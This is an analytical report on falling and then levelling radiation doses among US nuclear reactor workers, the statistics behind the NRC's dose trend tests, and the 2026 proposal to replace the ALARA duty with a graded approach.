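The average dose per reactor fell by 699 person-rem between 1983 and 2016. The changes ordered after Three Mile Island may account for about 300 of that. The remaining 400 or so, 57 percent of the fall, would be the combined effect of the ALARA duty, INPO, new technology, commercial incentives and every other cause.

The binding form of the duty can account for less of the fall, at most 21 percent, because only 149 person-rem of it came after the duty became binding in January 1994. If reductions are measured proportionally, the maximum is about half, because the dose fell by 73 percent before that date and by another 73 percent after it. Both figures would be somewhat higher if some plants complied early, after the 1991 revision.

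The evidence above sets no comparable lower limit on the duty's share of the fall. Plants might have made nearly all the same reductions for the sake of shorter outages and better rankings. The duty probably had some effect, since it gave plants dose goals, ALARA staff and a reason to compare methods before each job. But that is a judgement about how organisations behave, and the dose record does not confirm it.

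Several official accounts claim more than this. The NRC's volume for 1995 says that dose trends can be used to evaluate the "effectiveness" of the agency's and licensees' ALARA efforts, which assumes that those efforts caused the trends. The 2024 volume describes the trends more loosely, as outcomes of how licensees carry out the NRC's radiation protection framework. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists causes ranging from regulatory pressure to water chemistry but gives no estimate for any of them.

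Critics of the duty also make an untested claim. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC argues that parts of its standards are so subjective that they lead to overly cautious decisions and are open to "selective or inconsistent enforcement". The NRC may be right about enforcement, but if plants reduce doses mainly for other reasons, the duty is not what makes them cautious. Deleting the duty while INPO's rankings and the cost of outages stay in place would be the first direct test of its effect.

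## Did the improvement level off, and why?

Workers at the average American reactor received a combined 54 person-rem in 2016 and 53 in 2024. Those two figures alone suggest that a decline of more than thirty years has stopped. However, the averages in the NRC's volume for 2024 show a less clear pattern in the years between, and different trends for the two reactor types.

| Dose per reactor (person-rem) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
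|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors | 54 | 65 | 59 | 53 | 52 | 57 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| PWRs | 31 | 37 | 34 | 27 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| BWRs | 98 | 118 | 111 | 105 | 95 | 108 | 100 | 116 | 95 |

### When did the decline stop?

The answer depends heavily on the starting year, and 2016 is a poor choice because the dose was unusually low that year. The NRC attributed the low dose mainly to a 20 percent drop in refuelling outage hours. The next table gives the change up to 2024 from four starting years, and the slope of a straight line fitted to all the years in between.

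| Starting year | Change in dose per reactor by 2024 | Slope of fitted line (person-rem a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −26% | −1.4 |
| 2016 | −3% | −0.4 |
| 2017 | −19% | −0.8 |
| 2019 | 0% | +0.7 |

The trend shows steady progress if measured from 2017 but a slight rise in doses if measured from 2019. Three-year means are more reliable because they smooth out the refuelling cycle.

| Mean dose per reactor (person-rem) | All reactors | PWRs | BWRs |
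|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 191 | 145 | 280 |
| 2004–2006 | 105 | 79 | 157 |
| 2014–2016 | 65 | 42 | 110 |
| 2018–2020 | 55 | 31 | 104 |
| 2022–2024 | 56 | 32 | 104 |

As the dose shrinks, the same percentage improvement saves fewer person-rem each year, so the percentage rate is the fairer measure. The dose fell 5.8 percent a year over the first decade in the table, 4.7 percent over the second, and still 4.4 percent between 2014–2016 and 2018–2020. The average then rose slightly, so the levelling began around 2019, not 2016.

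BWRs levelled off sooner than PWRs. The BWR average fell only 5 percent between 2014–2016 and 2018–2020, while the PWR average fell 27 percent. The PWR average reached its low of 27 person-rem in 2019 and has been 32 in each of the last four years.

Six flat years may not mean that plants have run out of improvements, because doses have levelled off before and then fallen again. The average for all reactors was 107 person-rem in 2001 and 106 in 2006, but by 2012 it was 77. The PWR average stayed at 55 or 56 from 2010 to 2012, dropped to 35 in a single year, rose to 51, and then resumed its fall.

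The scatter in the yearly figures limits what anyone can conclude from so short a period. From 2016 to 2024, the fitted line falls by 0.4 person-rem a year, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 1.0. The old pace of about 5 percent a year would mean a fall of nearly 3 person-rem, well outside that range, but the range includes both a decline of 2 or 3 percent a year and a slow increase.

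### The NRC's test and the outage calendar

Each year, the NRC tests whether the latest average differs significantly from the mean of the previous five. It divides the difference by a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the five earlier values divided by √5. With five values, the result must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 95 percent level.

The NRC compared the 2024 dose per reactor, 53 person-rem, with the five earlier values of 53, 52, 57, 55 and 60. Their mean is 55.4, with a standard deviation of 3.2 and a standard error of 1.4. The 2024 figure is 2.4 below the mean, or 1.7 standard errors, so the NRC reported no significant change. The dose would have had to differ from the mean by about 4 person-rem for the change to be significant.

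This test is bad at detecting slow trends because its baseline moves with the doses. The baseline is the mean of the five earlier years, which are centered three years back. If the average falls by 1 person-rem a year, the latest value is only about 3 below that mean, short of the 4 needed to detect a change. The baseline also falls by 1 each year, so the gap stays at about 3. Doses could fall by 10 person-rem in a decade while most of the yearly tests detected no change, and a slow rise could be missed in the same way.

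The test can also make the opposite error and flag ordinary scatter as a significant change, because it treats the latest year's value as exact when it varies as much as any earlier year's. For BWRs, the NRC reported a statistically significant increase in 2023, when the average reached 116 person-rem, and a statistically significant decrease a year later, when it was 95. Allowing for the scatter of the latest year multiplies the standard error by √6, or about 2.4, and then neither change is significant.

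The change between those two years was mostly in which plants had outages. Perry in Ohio recorded 425 person-rem in 2023, when it had 63 outage days, and 37 in 2024, when it had 10. River Bend in Louisiana went from 293 to 27. Together, the doses at these two plants fell by 654 person-rem, almost as much as the net fall of 664 for all 31 BWRs. The median BWR dose rose slightly, from 81 person-rem to 84. Among PWRs, Shearon Harris in North Carolina recorded 0.3 person-rem in 2023, when it had no outage days, and 20 in 2024, when it refuelled.

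From 2005 to 2023, the BWR average was higher in every odd year than in the even years on either side, except in 2019, when it was lower than in 2018. This is probably because many BWRs have refueling outages every two years, and more of these fall in odd years. Comparing an odd year with an even one is therefore biased. The three-year means above avoid this because each contains exactly one odd year.

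The NRC's figures do not support a simple adjustment for outage hours. In 2011, total outage hours rose 32 percent, and the NRC attributed an increase of only 1 percent in dose per reactor to them. The NRC reported that total outage hours fell 53 percent in 2021, yet dose per reactor rose 11 percent. The 53 percent figure looks doubtful, because plants achieved 93 percent of their maximum output in 2020 and 94 percent in 2021, and halving the time out of service should have raised that share by more than one percentage point. Dose per refuelling outage at each plant would be a better measure, since it would not depend on how many outages fall in a given year.

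The NRC's commentary expresses more confidence than its test supports. In the 2024 volume, the NRC notes that the average has stayed below 90 person-rem for 15 years and has been decreasing overall since 1994, and takes this as a sign that licensees are carrying out ALARA successfully. Both observations are correct, but they would remain so for many years after the improvement had ended.

### Individual doses levelled off first

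Between 1994 and 2016, most of the fall in dose per reactor came from lower individual doses, which stopped falling around 2012. With each travelling worker counted once, the average reactor worker with a measurable dose received 0.138 rem in 2012 and 0.137 rem in 2024. Over the same years, the number of such workers fell 39 percent, from 58,282 to 35,720, and the collective dose also fell 39 percent. So nearly all of the reduction in collective dose since 2012 came from exposing fewer workers, partly because 11 fewer reactors were running but mainly because each reactor exposed fewer.

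The number of workers with a measurable dose then stopped falling too. With each worker counted once per plant, the average reactor had 765 such workers in 2012, 558 in 2019 and 560 in 2024.

The highest individual doses have risen and fallen without a clear trend. The number of reactor workers who received 1 rem or more was 709 in 2012, 349 in 2016, 771 in 2023 and 374 in 2024. The 2023 figure was the highest since 2011, and it came in an odd-numbered year, when more BWRs refuel.

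Work can get safer even when the average dose per worker stays flat. If a plant replaces a crew of ten with a crew of six who do the job in 60 percent of the person-hours, the collective dose falls. That is a real gain, but the average dose per worker stays the same, so the six who still do the job don't benefit.

### Are the worst plants still catching up?

Plants with similar equipment still have different doses, so if they have stopped improving, it is probably not because nothing more was possible. The table shows the sites with the lowest and highest average dose per reactor over 2022–2024.

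| | Lowest site (person-rem) | Average (person-rem) | Highest site (person-rem) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWRs | Shearon Harris, 13 | 32 | Watts Bar, 57 | 4.5 |
| BWRs | Peach Bottom, 64 | 104 | Fermi 2, 306 | 4.8 |

Fermi 2 in Michigan is an outlier. The next highest BWR site, LaSalle in Illinois, had 174 person-rem per reactor.

The gap was much wider in the 1980s, when some PWRs had up to 23 times as much dose per unit of electricity as Kewaunee and Prairie Island. The rest of the industry has since caught up with Prairie Island, which is still running. Its reactors averaged 26 person-rem a year in 2022–2024, only a fifth below the PWR average. Per unit of electricity, its workers received about twice the average dose, partly because its reactors spent 211 days out of service in 2024.

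It is harder to tell whether plants are still converging. The NRC lists how much each site's three-year average changed from the previous period, so one can calculate the averages for 2021–2023. In that period, the BWR sites ranged from about 53 to about 252 person-rem, a ratio of 4.8, the same as a year later. For PWRs, the ratio fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 over that year. The two periods share two of their three years, so the ratios could not have changed much. A proper test would track the spread over decades, using the site-by-site doses that the NRC publishes back to 1973.

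The ranking is also unstable. The NRC sorts sites into quartiles by their three-year average to help decide how many hours to spend inspecting each one. Half of the 20 BWR sites changed quartile between 2021–2023 and 2022–2024. Cooper went from the first quartile to the second after its average rose by 60 percent, and Columbia went from the fourth to the second after its average halved. Some of the apparent gap between good and bad plants is therefore due to whether they had a large job in the period. Fermi 2, LaSalle and Perry, however, were in the worst quartile both times.

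In 2022–2024, the sites in the best quartile averaged 69 person-rem per reactor for BWRs and 19 for PWRs. If every reactor matched the best-quartile average for its type, the industry's yearly dose would fall by roughly 36 percent, from about 5,200 person-rem to about 3,300. This probably overstates the possible reduction, because the best quartile always includes some plants that happened to need less high-dose work during the three years.

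### When is another reduction worth its cost?

Since ALARA does not ask for the lowest possible dose, a plateau is not in itself a failure. Cost-benefit analysis gives the stopping point a definite form. A plant should adopt a measure if

cost of the measure < dose it saves × money value of a person-rem

The NRC's current money value is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) derives it by multiplying the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk estimate of 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem by a "value of a statistical life" of $9.0 million. The product is $5,220, which the NRC rounds to $5,200. The $9.0 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

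When regulators first debated a dollar value per person-rem in the 1970s, the estimates in the studies they had ranged from $10 to $980. The Commission found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim value, which it kept for 20 years before raising it to $2,000 in 1995. In its Federal Register notice, NRC (2022), the agency recommends repeating any analysis with values 50 percent below and above $5,200, a range of $2,600 to $7,800, because the inputs are very uncertain.

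Workers at American reactors received 4,903 person-rem in 2024. At $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, the formula would justify spending at most $25.5 million a year to eliminate that dose at all 93 reactors, with a range from $12.7 million to $38.2 million. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024, so the central figure is about $34 million in 2024 prices. In 2014 dollars, it averages $274,000 per reactor, or about $166,000 for a PWR and $494,000 for a BWR. At the electricity price assumed earlier, a large reactor loses $274,000 in sales in about nine hours of outage.

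Bringing every reactor down to the best-quartile average would save about 1,900 person-rem a year. By the same formula, that is worth about $10 million a year across the industry, or $105,000 per reactor, which would not cover much of the cost of new valves or a full-time engineer. At Fermi 2, however, the dose was about 237 person-rem above the best-quartile BWR average, an excess worth $1.2 million a year.

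The same arithmetic helps explain why doses might level off. Suppose a measure costs *C* dollars a year and cuts a plant's dose by a fraction *f*. If the plant's yearly dose is *D* and a person-rem is worth *V*, the measure pays only while

*D* > *C* ÷ (*f* × *V*)

If averting one person-rem is worth $5,200, a program that costs $100,000 a year and cuts dose by 10 percent is worthwhile only at a reactor with more than 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 5,200) = 192 person-rem a year. The average American reactor was above that level in 1995 and has been below it since 1996. The program would still cut dose by 10 percent today, but 10 percent of 53 person-rem is a much smaller benefit than 10 percent of 198. If technology and prices stay fixed, each reduction in dose makes further reductions harder to justify.

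Changes that last for years look better because a plant can count the savings from every year, but some still fail the test. In 2014 dollars, Westinghouse's 1982 estimates for replacing cobalt-bearing parts early are roughly $8,000 and $32,000 per person-rem, both above the top of the NRC's range.

The point at which the rule stops requiring further dose reduction also depends on who sets the dollar value of a person-rem. The lead blankets in the earlier valve repair were worth $1,600 at $10,000 per person-rem, but only $832 at the NRC's figure. If they cost $1,000 to hang, a plant using the higher figure would hang them and a plant using the NRC's would not, and both would be following the rule correctly.

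Plants generally place a higher dollar value on an averted person-rem than the NRC does, so most have probably gone further than the agency's own formula requires. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that guidance for the NRC's proposed rule will accept a comparison between a measure's cost and the dollar value of an averted person-rem, with $5,200 as an example. According to the American Institute of Physics, licensees could use such comparisons to show that more protection is not reasonable. A plant that lowered its own value to $5,200 could justify dropping some of the measures it now repeats at every outage, which would raise its doses.

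### How many deaths does the remaining dose imply?

Under the LNT model, the Environmental Protection Agency's coefficient gives 4,903 × 0.00058 = 2.8 eventual cancer deaths from the 2024 dose. The rounder figure used earlier, 5 per 10,000 person-rem, gives 2.5. So one year of operating the country's reactors would be expected to cause two or three deaths among their workers over the following decades.

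The true number of deaths could plausibly be lower or higher. The coefficient is for the whole US population, including children, who are more sensitive to radiation than adults, so it probably overstates the risk to workers. If it is double the true value, the dose implies 1.4 deaths, and if it is half the true value, 5.7. If radiation causes no deaths below some threshold and these workers' doses are under it, the number is zero.

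The linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts two or three extra cancer deaths among the 35,700 reactor workers with a measurable dose in 2024. Counting deaths can't test that prediction, because around 7,000 of these workers will die of solid cancers anyway at the usual American rate. The money value of a person-rem is hard to check for the same reason, since it is based on the same risk coefficient. If LNT overstates the risk at these doses, dose reductions may have passed the reasonable optimum years ago.

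### What could explain the levelling off?

There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different about what is happening inside the plants.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Plants have reached the reasonable optimum | The measures that plants turn down cost more per person-rem than the plants' own money values. Plants with higher values have lower doses. |
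| One-time measures have run out | Each plant's dose flattens some years after its last big change, whatever money value it uses. A new technique restarts the decline. |
| Ageing offsets further gains | Doses for routine jobs keep falling, while doses from repairing worn parts rise, mainly at older reactors. |
| Effort has weakened | Plants cut ALARA staff, training or money values, and the same job under the same conditions gives workers a higher dose than before. |

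The first explanation is plausible for most PWRs because, at 32 person-rem a year, few further reductions would be worth a large investment. It is much less plausible for the worst BWR sites, where even the NRC's modest dollar value per person-rem would justify spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

The NRC's increase in the value of a person-rem from $2,000 to $5,200 is a weak test of whether the money value determines where plants stop reducing doses. Most plants were already using values well above the old figure, so the change would have altered few decisions. Doses barely changed after the agency published the new figure in February 2022, with an average of 57 person-rem in 2021 and 56 over the next three years. A better test would use the differences between plants. Some operators will pay far more than others to avoid a person-rem, and comparing their doses, with allowance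 for reactor type and design, would show whether the money value matters.

The shape of the curve is consistent with plants running out of one-time improvements. Cobalt-60 decays slowly, so a plant that removed its last large source of cobalt in 2005 would still have had about 16 percent of the old deposit's radiation in 2019. The benefit of changes made in the 1990s and 2000s would therefore have run out at about the time the decline stopped. Doses at French PWRs have also been steady since about 2010, which suggests a limit in the technology because those plants have different managers and a different regulator. The available evidence doesn't include a list of which plants made which changes and when, which researchers would need to check whether doses flattened first at the plants that acted first.

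Ageing reactors are the most natural explanation, given the industry's circumstances. The United States has built very few reactors since the 1990s, so the fleet's average age rises by almost a year every year. Between 2016 and 2024, seven reactors closed and dropped out of the averages, and only one new reactor, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, was added. But one reason to doubt that ageing has a large effect is that cobalt-60 builds up in a plant's pipes only to a limit. If cobalt enters the pipes at a constant rate, decay eventually balances it, and the cobalt-60 reaches about 93 percent of its final level after 20 years. Reactors that are 40 years old are well past that point, so if age still raises doses, it must do so mainly through repairs.

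The other is the ranking of the plants. Oconee in South Carolina, whose three PWRs opened in 1973 and 1974, had 18 person-rem per reactor in 2022–2024, the fourth lowest of 34 PWR sites. Watts Bar in Tennessee had the highest of the 34, even though its second unit began commercial operation only in November 2016. Among BWRs, Dresden's two units date from the early 1970s and had the third-lowest dose, while Fermi 2, which opened in 1988, had the highest. Age evidently does not determine which plants have low doses. It could still add a few person-rem to all of them each year, cancelling improvements elsewhere, and a comparison between plants would not reveal this. A breakdown of dose by type of work, like the one that explained the peak of the early 1980s, would show whether this is happening.

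Weaker effort is the hardest explanation to test, because no public series tracks ALARA staff or budgets. Individual doses rose in 2023 but fell back in 2024, so the rise may not reflect weaker effort. There are still reasons to expect some easing off. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants to match their planning effort to their performance, so a plant with good results can properly do less. The NRC's quartiles also give sites a reason to ease off, since a site with low doses can expect fewer inspection hours. However, there is always a worst quartile, so a site that stops improving while others continue will eventually attract more attention.

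These explanations can all be partly true, and the first two are hard to tell apart, because the dose figures look the same whether plants have run out of known methods or the remaining ones cost too much, say $50,000 per person-rem. If cost is the obstacle, cheaper robots or a higher dollar value on avoided dose would restart the decline, as something evidently did after 2006. If the known methods are used up, only a new technique would. ALARA committees are in the best position to know which is the case, because they see the proposals their plants turned down and what each would have cost.

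## Why do some governments now want to drop or narrow ALARA?

Opponents of ALARA had tried to remove it from American law before. In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions against LNT, which argued that low doses are good for people. Their proposals included deleting ALARA, doubling the yearly limit for workers to 10 rem and raising the public's limit from 0.1 rem to match. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021. It found no compelling evidence of a benefit and defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. Five years later the agency itself proposed deleting ALARA. It has not adopted the petitioners' scientific claims and argues mostly from how the duty works in practice.

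### From the executive order to the proposed rule

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. The order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. According to the American Institute of Physics, it claims that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", and its example is that nuclear plants must protect people against radiation below naturally occurring levels. It also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, which are fixed doses below which a regulator treats radiation as safe.

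The example is accurate. Americans receive an average of about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and reactor workers with a measurable dose received an average of 0.137 rem from the plants in 2024. But if the linear model is right, a dose from work adds the same risk whatever the natural background is, so the comparison with background doesn't show whether reducing that dose is worth the cost.

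In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, published a report that argued for eliminating ALARA and raising dose limits for workers and the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) that the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory and has its own radiation rules, has already stopped using ALARA.

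The NRC announced its own proposal in a press release on 1 July 2026, arguing that ALARA as a separate expectation can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit" (NRC, 2026).

The NRC did not accept all of the order's suggestions. It considered determinate limits for cancer risk but concluded that the science does not support them, so it kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. A 2020 analysis it cites found that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a reprint of Holland & Knight's analysis, argues that keeping LNT makes the rule more likely to survive a court challenge, because the NRC reached the same conclusion about the model in 2021. By the same reasoning, deleting ALARA looks more vulnerable to challenge, because the NRC defended the duty in 2021 and must now explain why it changed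 its position.

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to issue final rules, so the deadline was 23 November 2026 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reported that the NRC still expected in March to meet it. The agency then planned to publish the radiation proposal on 30 April, but published it on 15 July. By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's schedule (2026) listed 17 February 2027 for the final rule, which had not appeared by late November.

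The final text may differ from the proposal. The NRC finished another rule under the same order, on disputed licensing cases, in November 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew two of the changes it had proposed for that rule, including limits on representation by non-lawyers.

### What would replace ALARA?

The NRC would replace ALARA with what it calls a graded approach to dose management, in which fixed dose levels trigger particular protective steps. The proposal gives these examples for workers:

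| Expected yearly dose | What the licensee must do or may do |
|---|---|
| Any | Survey for radiation, control access, store material properly, post warning signs |
| Above 0.1 rem | Train workers in radiation protection |
| Above 0.5 rem | Monitor each worker's dose |
| Above 5 rem | May use a special procedure to exceed the yearly limit |

Almost all of these steps already exist in the regulations. The NRC's examples include no fixed step between 0.5 and 5 rem, the range where ALARA now has most of its effect. The agency plans to cover this range with guidance on measures such as shielding and extra planning, and licensees could weigh the cost of each measure against the monetary value of the dose it prevents.

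The valve repair described earlier shows what might change. Each of the four fitters would receive 0.1 rem, and lead blankets would save 0.16 person-rem, worth $832 at the NRC's figure. If the blankets cost $500 to hang, a plant under ALARA should hang them. Under the proposal, fitters who do only a few such jobs a year stay below 0.5 rem, and none of the listed steps would call for blankets. The NRC describes the cost comparison as an acceptable reason to leave a measure out, but does not clearly require plants to adopt every measure that passes it.

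The graded approach also changes the aim. The present rule requires licensees to keep doses as far below the limit as is reasonable, while the NRC defines the graded approach as a way to give "reasonable assurance" that nobody exceeds the limit. A plant whose workers average 0.1 rem a year already meets that aim by a wide margin, so it would have no regulatory reason to reduce doses further.

The proposal keeps the yearly limit of 5 rem but, according to the American Nuclear Society, would let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year as long as the five-year average stays below 5 rem. The most a worker could receive over five years would still be 25 rem. The ICRP recommends a maximum of 10 rem over five years, which a worker could receive in a single year under the proposal. Few reactor workers come near these levels. Of the 52,082 measurable doses that reactors reported in 2024, counting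 travelling workers once at each plant, only seven reached 2 rem.

Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told the society that she could not see how to extend the yearly limit without considering lifetime exposure. She also worries that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses, which would make it hard to tell whether they had freely consented. But she favours the graded approach in principle, with individual monitoring starting at 0.1 rem instead of 0.5 rem.

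The proposal would also raise the NRC's benchmark for the yearly dose that a licensee's releases may give a member of the public, from 0.01 to 0.025 rem. The agency calculates that 70 years at the new level would raise the risk of fatal cancer by about 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 at the current level. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, pointed out that the present low levels make it easy for the industry to rebut claims that its plants harm their neighbours, and that even small increases would make this harder.

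The NRC's claim that its approach still meets international standards, which include the ALARA principle under the name of optimisation, is open to doubt. The agency argues that optimisation has superseded ALARA, but the IAEA definition it quotes describes optimisation as finding the level of protection at which doses are as low as reasonably achievable. A licensee can complete a list of fixed steps without ever looking for that level. The NRC replies that American licensees would optimise by following its regulations and the practices prescribed for doses below the limits.

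### Does ALARA lack a stopping point?

Critics mainly object that ALARA never lets a licensee stop reducing doses. Some go further and claim that licensees must cut doses regardless of the economic impact. The regulation's wording contradicts this, because the duty applies "to the extent practical" and the definition requires licensees to take the economics of improvements into account. The NRC confirms in its 2026 proposal that its 2021 reading of the duty, which did not demand the lowest possible dose, "remains true today".

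The NRC argues that, in practice, the test of reasonableness has gradually turned into an expectation that licensees will apply any available means of reducing dose, "regardless of its reasonableness". In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, a statement on the proposal, NRC chair Ho Nieh calls this an "open-ended expectation". His criticism falls partly on his own agency, whose inspectors enforce the rule.

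The agency offers little evidence for this account. In explaining the change, it cites no case in which inspectors forced a plant to adopt an unreasonable measure and gives no count of penalties. Its main evidence is that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that most spend more than the NRC's own figure. But outage costs and INPO's rankings may also explain that spending. High spending would be evidence of regulatory pressure only if plants said they spent the money to satisfy inspectors.

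Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, supports the deletion. She told Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that ALARA was "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent measures, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. Bahadori approves of the principle but agrees that people have consistently misinterpreted it. Both are specialists, so their judgements carry some weight even without case records.

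Nieh compares ALARA to a traffic law that sets a limit of 55 miles per hour and then tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argues that drivers would not know whether to do 50, 45 or 25. But American traffic law already includes a similar open-ended duty, which weakens the comparison. Besides obeying the posted limit, drivers must generally go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, so a driver doing 55 in fog can get a ticket. Drivers can dispute what counts as reasonable, but states keep the duty because no fixed limit suits every road in all conditions.

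The NRC seems to object partly to how strict the ALARA requirements are, and not only to how vague they are. If vagueness were the only fault, the agency could have kept the duty and defined when a licensee had done enough, for example by declaring that a plant complies if it adopts every measure costing less than $5,200 per person-rem. It considered issuing a clarification but decided that this would not solve the problem for good. It had tried something similar in 1975, when it wrote numerical design objectives for reactor releases into its rules. Those objectives settled how much was enough, yet the 2026 proposal calls them excessively cautious too.

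Martinez accepts that ALARA is subjective but suspects that some of the changes would bring in "a different type of subjectivity". The NRC's dollar value for avoided dose illustrates her point. A measure that costs $6,500 per person-rem fails the test at the NRC's central figure of $5,200 but passes at the top of the NRC's range, $7,800.

### Britain and the "ratchet"

British critics make a related charge against ALARP, the British form of the duty. In 2025, a government-appointed taskforce published its Nuclear Regulatory Review, which argued that the duty works as a ratchet. When a plant reduces its doses, the regulator comes to treat the lower level as normal, and the next reduction starts from there. The review recommended that regulators apply the duty more in proportion to the risk, so Britain is debating whether to narrow the duty, while the American proposal would delete it.

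The best example is from 2006, when British nuclear inspectors lowered some of the numerical targets they use to judge a plant's doses. They did this because average doses had fallen, even though estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed.

Whether that was a mistake depends on why the average fell. By the cost test described earlier, a measure that costs $100,000 a year and cuts dose by 10 percent saves dose worth $104,000 at a plant with 200 person-rem a year, but only $52,000 at a plant with 100. If most plants have reached 100 by other means, a regulator who then lowers the target is asking for spending that fails the test. But the average may instead have fallen because a new technique cut the price of the measure to $40,000. Plants that have not adopted it should then do so, and lowering the target is a sensible way to tell them. To distinguish these cases, the inspectors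 would need to know what the reductions cost as well as how far average doses fell.

A ratchet can also discourage plants from reducing doses. Economists use the term for a pattern in Soviet planning, where factories that beat their quota received a higher one the next year, so managers learned not to beat it by much. A plant manager who expects a low dose to become next year's target has the same reason not to reduce doses as far as possible.

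The formal American rules show little sign of a ratchet. The NRC has kept the 5-rem limit throughout, and when its staff recommended work toward a lower limit in 2012, the commissioners refused. Doses also levelled off around 2019, when they should have kept falling if inspectors had been tightening their expectations from year to year. But a ratchet could raise costs without lowering doses much, if plants were spending more and more on measures that achieved less and less. The national record does not include data on what plants spend on dose reduction, which would settle the matter.

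Sizewell B does not fit the ratchet pattern either. Its collective dose has risen since the targets came down, although the British targets apply to individual doses.

### What would the change save?

The NRC's draft analysis estimates that the whole proposal would save about $10.5 million a year, of which about $9.5 million would go to the industry, $704,000 to the NRC and $244,000 to state regulators. The total includes savings from lighter reporting and more flexible dose calculations, so deleting ALARA accounts for only part of it.

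If the industry's saving were split among only the 93 reactors, each would save about $102,000, which a large reactor earns in three and a half hours at the electricity price assumed earlier. The true figure is lower because hospitals, fuel plants and radiography firms would share the saving.

At the NRC's own value of about $6,900 per person-rem in 2024 prices, about 1,500 extra person-rem a year would cancel the $10.5 million saving. That is 22 percent of the dose that licensees reported to the NRC in 2024. By the agency's formula, then, the change saves money if doses stay flat or rise a little, and loses money if they rise by much more than a fifth. The break-even percentage is somewhat lower once the unreported doses at state-licensed firms are included.

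Bahadori calls the savings "quite small" and suggests that workers could cancel them out by asking for more pay if their doses or perceived risk rose. The industry's saving comes to $225 a year for each of the 42,352 people with a measurable dose in 2024, so a small raise would be enough.

The NRC's stronger argument concerns reactors that nobody has built yet. According to McDermott, Nieh expects no major changes at existing large plants but believes that designers of smaller reactors could work faster if they knew exactly what the NRC required. Designers choose the thickness of shielding before there are any worker doses to measure, so an open-ended duty may be harder for them to satisfy than for an operator with decades of records. Nieh links the urgency to demand for electricity from data centres and artificial intelligence. The case for deleting ALARA therefore depends heavily on faster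 design, but the draft analysis gives no figure for that gain and notes that it could not quantify some benefits.

### What could dose records show after ALARA?

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, predicts that without the ALARA duty, companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers. The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's own practices to keep doses low. Plant records from before and after the deletion could eventually show who is right, though the comparison would be far from perfect. The duty's introduction did not provide such a comparison.

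Removing ALARA may change little at first. Existing radiation protection programs would comply with the new rule, and the NRC stresses that licensees may keep them. The practical effect depends on how deeply ALARA is written into procedures, licence conditions, contracts and state law, according to National Law Review. Many plants would formally follow the duty for years after the NRC removed it.

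Physical factors would also delay any effect on doses. Plants have already replaced much of their cobalt-bearing metal, and the resulting dose reductions will last even if the rule changes. If a plant cut back on purifying its water, cobalt-60 would build up in its pipes over several years. Doses would respond sooner to cuts in temporary shielding, rehearsals and job planning, because crews need these for every outage. An early rise would therefore suggest that plants had cut back on these measures, but two or three years of flat doses would be little evidence about the long run.

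If the final rule appears in February 2027, the first full calendar year without the duty will probably be 2028, and plants will report that year's doses by 30 April 2029. One year of data would prove little, because the yearly average per reactor varied with a standard deviation of 3.2 person-rem between 2019 and 2023. A single later year's average would have to differ from the earlier mean by nearly 10 person-rem, or 18 percent, to be convincing. Comparing the mean for 2028–2030 with the mean for 2024–2026 would lower the detectable change to about 7 person-rem, or 13 percent, and plants would report the last of those doses by April 2031.

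A smaller rise could go unnoticed. An extra 7 person-rem a year at each of 93 reactors would total about 650 person-rem a year, which under LNT implies roughly one additional cancer death every three years.

Researchers could improve on the simple comparison by using plants abroad as a control group. Countries that follow the ICRP would keep their optimisation duty, and ISOE records doses at their plants. If American averages rose while French and Swedish ones stayed level, the rule change would be a likely explanation. The Department of Energy's sites might show an effect sooner, because the department dropped ALARA first and publishes yearly dose figures, although its clean-up and weapons work differs a lot from running reactors.

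Radiographers would be the most informative group to study after a rule change, because they have no INPO rankings or outage costs to keep doses down in place of the ALARA duty. Their average measurable dose of 0.50 rem is also high enough for a change to matter to each person. Many radiography firms answer to state regulators, who would adopt the new rule at different times. This would allow a good comparison between states, but those firms don't have to report their doses to the NRC.

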